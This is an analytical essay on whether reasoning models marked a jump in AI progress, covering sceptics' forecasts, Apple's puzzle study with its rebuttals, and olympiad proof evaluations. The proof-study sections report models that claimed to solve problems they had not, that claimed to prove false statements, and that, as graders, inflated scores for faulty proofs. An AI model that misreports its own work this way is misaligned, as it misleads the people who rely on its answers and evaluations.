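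Taken literally, LeCun's argument ruled out what reasoning models later did. His wider view is that human-level AI needs systems that learn how the physical world works, and he left Meta to found a company that develops them. Mathematics scores provide little evidence for or against that view.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in his book *The Algebraic Mind* that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules and that simple neural networks do not explain how. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall. If he meant that progress would stop, the scores since then are evidence against his claim. His claim about symbols is harder to assess because a chain of thought is itself a series of written symbols. His supporters can say that developers had to add what he asked for, while his opponents can say that an ordinary network learned to handle symbols without special machinery.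 Unless Marcus specified in advance which kind of system would count, reasoning models cannot settle the dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in June 2024 that scaling laws predict a model's loss but not its abilities, and that scaling alone was very unlikely to produce AGI. Reasoning training was a new method, so it did not contradict this view. In 2025 they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Higher AIME scores are almost irrelevant to this claim, and testing it requires data on what companies do with AI.

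### A journalist who changed his forecast

Lovely predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of language models, such as GPT-5, would disappoint. He also wrote that models released since GPT-4 had brought only marginal improvements. In January 2025 he said he had been wrong, and that progress was continuing and might be accelerating. He pointed to o3's FrontierMath score and to SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had risen from 4.4 to about 72 per cent in a year.

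Lovely's original forecast was better than this suggests. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index barely rose in the year after GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 later disappointed many people. But he mistook a slowdown in one method for a slowdown in AI.

Some of the evidence that changed his mind was also weak. Independent tests did not confirm o3's FrontierMath score. He had also cited a study reporting that AI helped materials scientists discover 44 per cent more materials, and MIT later said the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion. His new view has still held up better than his old one, since progress continued at the faster rate.

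### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, gave sceptics their most widely discussed evidence. They wanted to control the difficulty of each problem and avoid questions that models might have seen in training. They noticed, for example, that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people had done better. The team used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

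| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present | 11 for n = 3 |
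| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, allowing up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move. Some of the tests also included o3-mini.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better, even when the ordinary models could use the same total number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the largest, both kinds scored practically zero.

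Shojaee and colleagues put most emphasis on how the reasoning models failed. As a puzzle grew, the models wrote more at first, but they wrote less near the size at which they began to fail completely, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it made only about four valid moves, even when the full solution took 11.

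Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the study, and some critics of language models took it as proof that the models do not reason at all. The researchers themselves noted that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning.

### Replies and retests

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen made two main objections and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

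The first was about the length of the answers. Lawsen estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write out each move, so n disks require roughly 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens. The limit of 64,000 tokens therefore leaves room for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not 13 (about 82,000). But most models failed before nine disks, and the final list for eight needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit itself cannot explain the collapse. Lawsen accepted this in a revised version and argued that models choose to stop early, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

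The second objection invalidated part of the study. Apple's team had used a three-person boat in the larger River Crossing puzzles, which made those with six or more pairs unsolvable, and had given models a score of zero for not solving them.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and nearly all succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. The trial was small. It also tested something different, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model may remember.

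In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks the first error came at around move 40 of 255, long before any limit on length could matter. In River Crossing, most models had already failed with three pairs. The researchers also repeated the tests on R1 without choosing tokens at random, and its performance still collapsed. R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles this way, compared with 18.2 per cent when tokens were chosen at random.

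In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) ran new tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, so that no answer had to be long. It still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing.

River Crossing gave a very different result, which showed that the number of people was a poor measure of difficulty. A puzzle can be solved if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. When the researchers kept to solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

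Scores can also collapse sharply without a sharp change in ability. The next table shows a model's chance of completing the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake if it has the same chance of getting each move right.

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% |

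At 99 per cent accuracy, adding three disks takes the model from usually succeeding to nearly always failing. A constant error rate does not fully explain the collapse, because Claude went wrong sooner with 12 disks than with 10. But it is a reason to doubt that reasoning suddenly stops at that point.

The Apple team did not test people either. According to Datatechvibe's *Apple Says AI Models Collapse When Facing Hard Puzzles*, Marcus himself made this point, noting that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

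The study still shows that models from the first half of 2025 were weak at carrying out long, exact procedures without tools. This is not evidence against a sudden jump, because reasoning training moved the point of failure to larger puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a gain of two disks means a solution about four times as long. Reasoning models also did better than standard models on medium-sized puzzles at equal token budgets, which suggests that the training did more than save users from sampling many answers.

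### Proofs at the USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical worry. They used the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs, whereas the AIME checks only final answers. The researchers gave models the six USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, and each model attempted every problem four times. Two experts marked each solution out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points.

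Most models scored under 5 per cent. o1-pro averaged 1.2 points and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.0. Only one of the 168 solutions from seven models was perfect, though the models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. Typical faults were unjustified steps, generalising from patterns in small cases without proof, and dismissing essential parts of a proof as trivial.

Some faults looked like side effects of reasoning training. Developers usually ask a model to put its final answer in a box so that a program can check it. QwQ, Alibaba's reasoning model, correctly found that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, then put only 2 in the box. Petrov and colleagues suggested that training methods like GRPO might not be enough for rigorous proofs, and judged that models were "still far from" producing them at olympiad level.

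Newer models overtook these scores quickly:

| Test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | Most models first tested | Under 5% |
| USAMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% |
| USAMO 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 30% |
| International Olympiad, July 2025 | Models tested by MathArena | Under 40% |
| International Olympiad, July 2025 | Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Gold-medal score |
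| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% |

The International Olympiad score for tested models comes from *MathArena* (2025), which evaluates models on new contests. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's gold-medal model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the human time limits. So four months after the proof study, the experimental models had far surpassed its results, while the models MathArena could test were still well behind them.

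The 98 per cent figure comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by researchers at the same two institutions as the original study. They used a panel of language models to grade the proofs, then checked every solution by hand. The manual check matters because in 2025 some models had inflated the scores of faulty proofs by as much as 22 times. The R1 update came out two months after the 2025 problems and may have been trained on solutions to them. GPT-5.5 came out only weeks after the 2026 contest, which left less time for the problems to enter its training data.

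Models' scores are no longer low, but one of the original criticisms still applies. When the researchers gave models false statements based on recent mathematics papers, the models still frequently claimed to have proved them. AI can now give mathematicians much more help than in 2025 if they already know that a statement is true, but anyone who needs to find out whether it is true still has to check the proof.

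### What a sceptic's surprise is worth as evidence

The proof study shows that a surprising result isn't always a jump in progress. Between March 2025 and the spring of 2026, scores on olympiad proofs went from almost zero to almost perfect, but the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about the rate reasoning models had already set. Anyone who used the first scores to judge how far away rigorous proofs were would have been badly surprised by progress that was fast but broadly on trend.

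The value of a surprise depends on how often the same person is surprised by ordinary progress. It multiplies the odds that a jump occurred by

chance of surprise if there was a jump ÷ chance of surprise if there was not

Suppose two forecasters would each be surprised by 90 per cent of jumps. The first is surprised by steady progress only 10 per cent of the time, so that forecaster's surprise multiplies the odds of a jump, relative to steady progress, by nine. The second expects too little and is surprised by steady progress 60 per cent of the time, so that forecaster's surprise raises the odds by only half.

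Many sceptics of language models resemble the second forecaster, as do the professionals who badly underestimated scores on MATH before reasoning models existed. Chollet is a harder case because scores on his puzzles had been low for years, as he had predicted. His surprise at o3 therefore carries more weight than that of someone who had often been wrong. But Patel's friends, who had expected developers to add this kind of reasoning soon, would have had less cause for surprise. Chollet's reaction is thus good evidence that he had overestimated how hard it would be to add reasoning to a language model. The evidence for a jump on the puzzles comes from the scores themselves.

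Sceptics rarely attached probabilities to their claims, so it is hard to measure how much they changed their minds. Christiano, by contrast, had said in advance how much an Olympiad gold medal would change his view. If sceptics did the same, and stated which scores they expected, their surprise at the next new method would be much better evidence.
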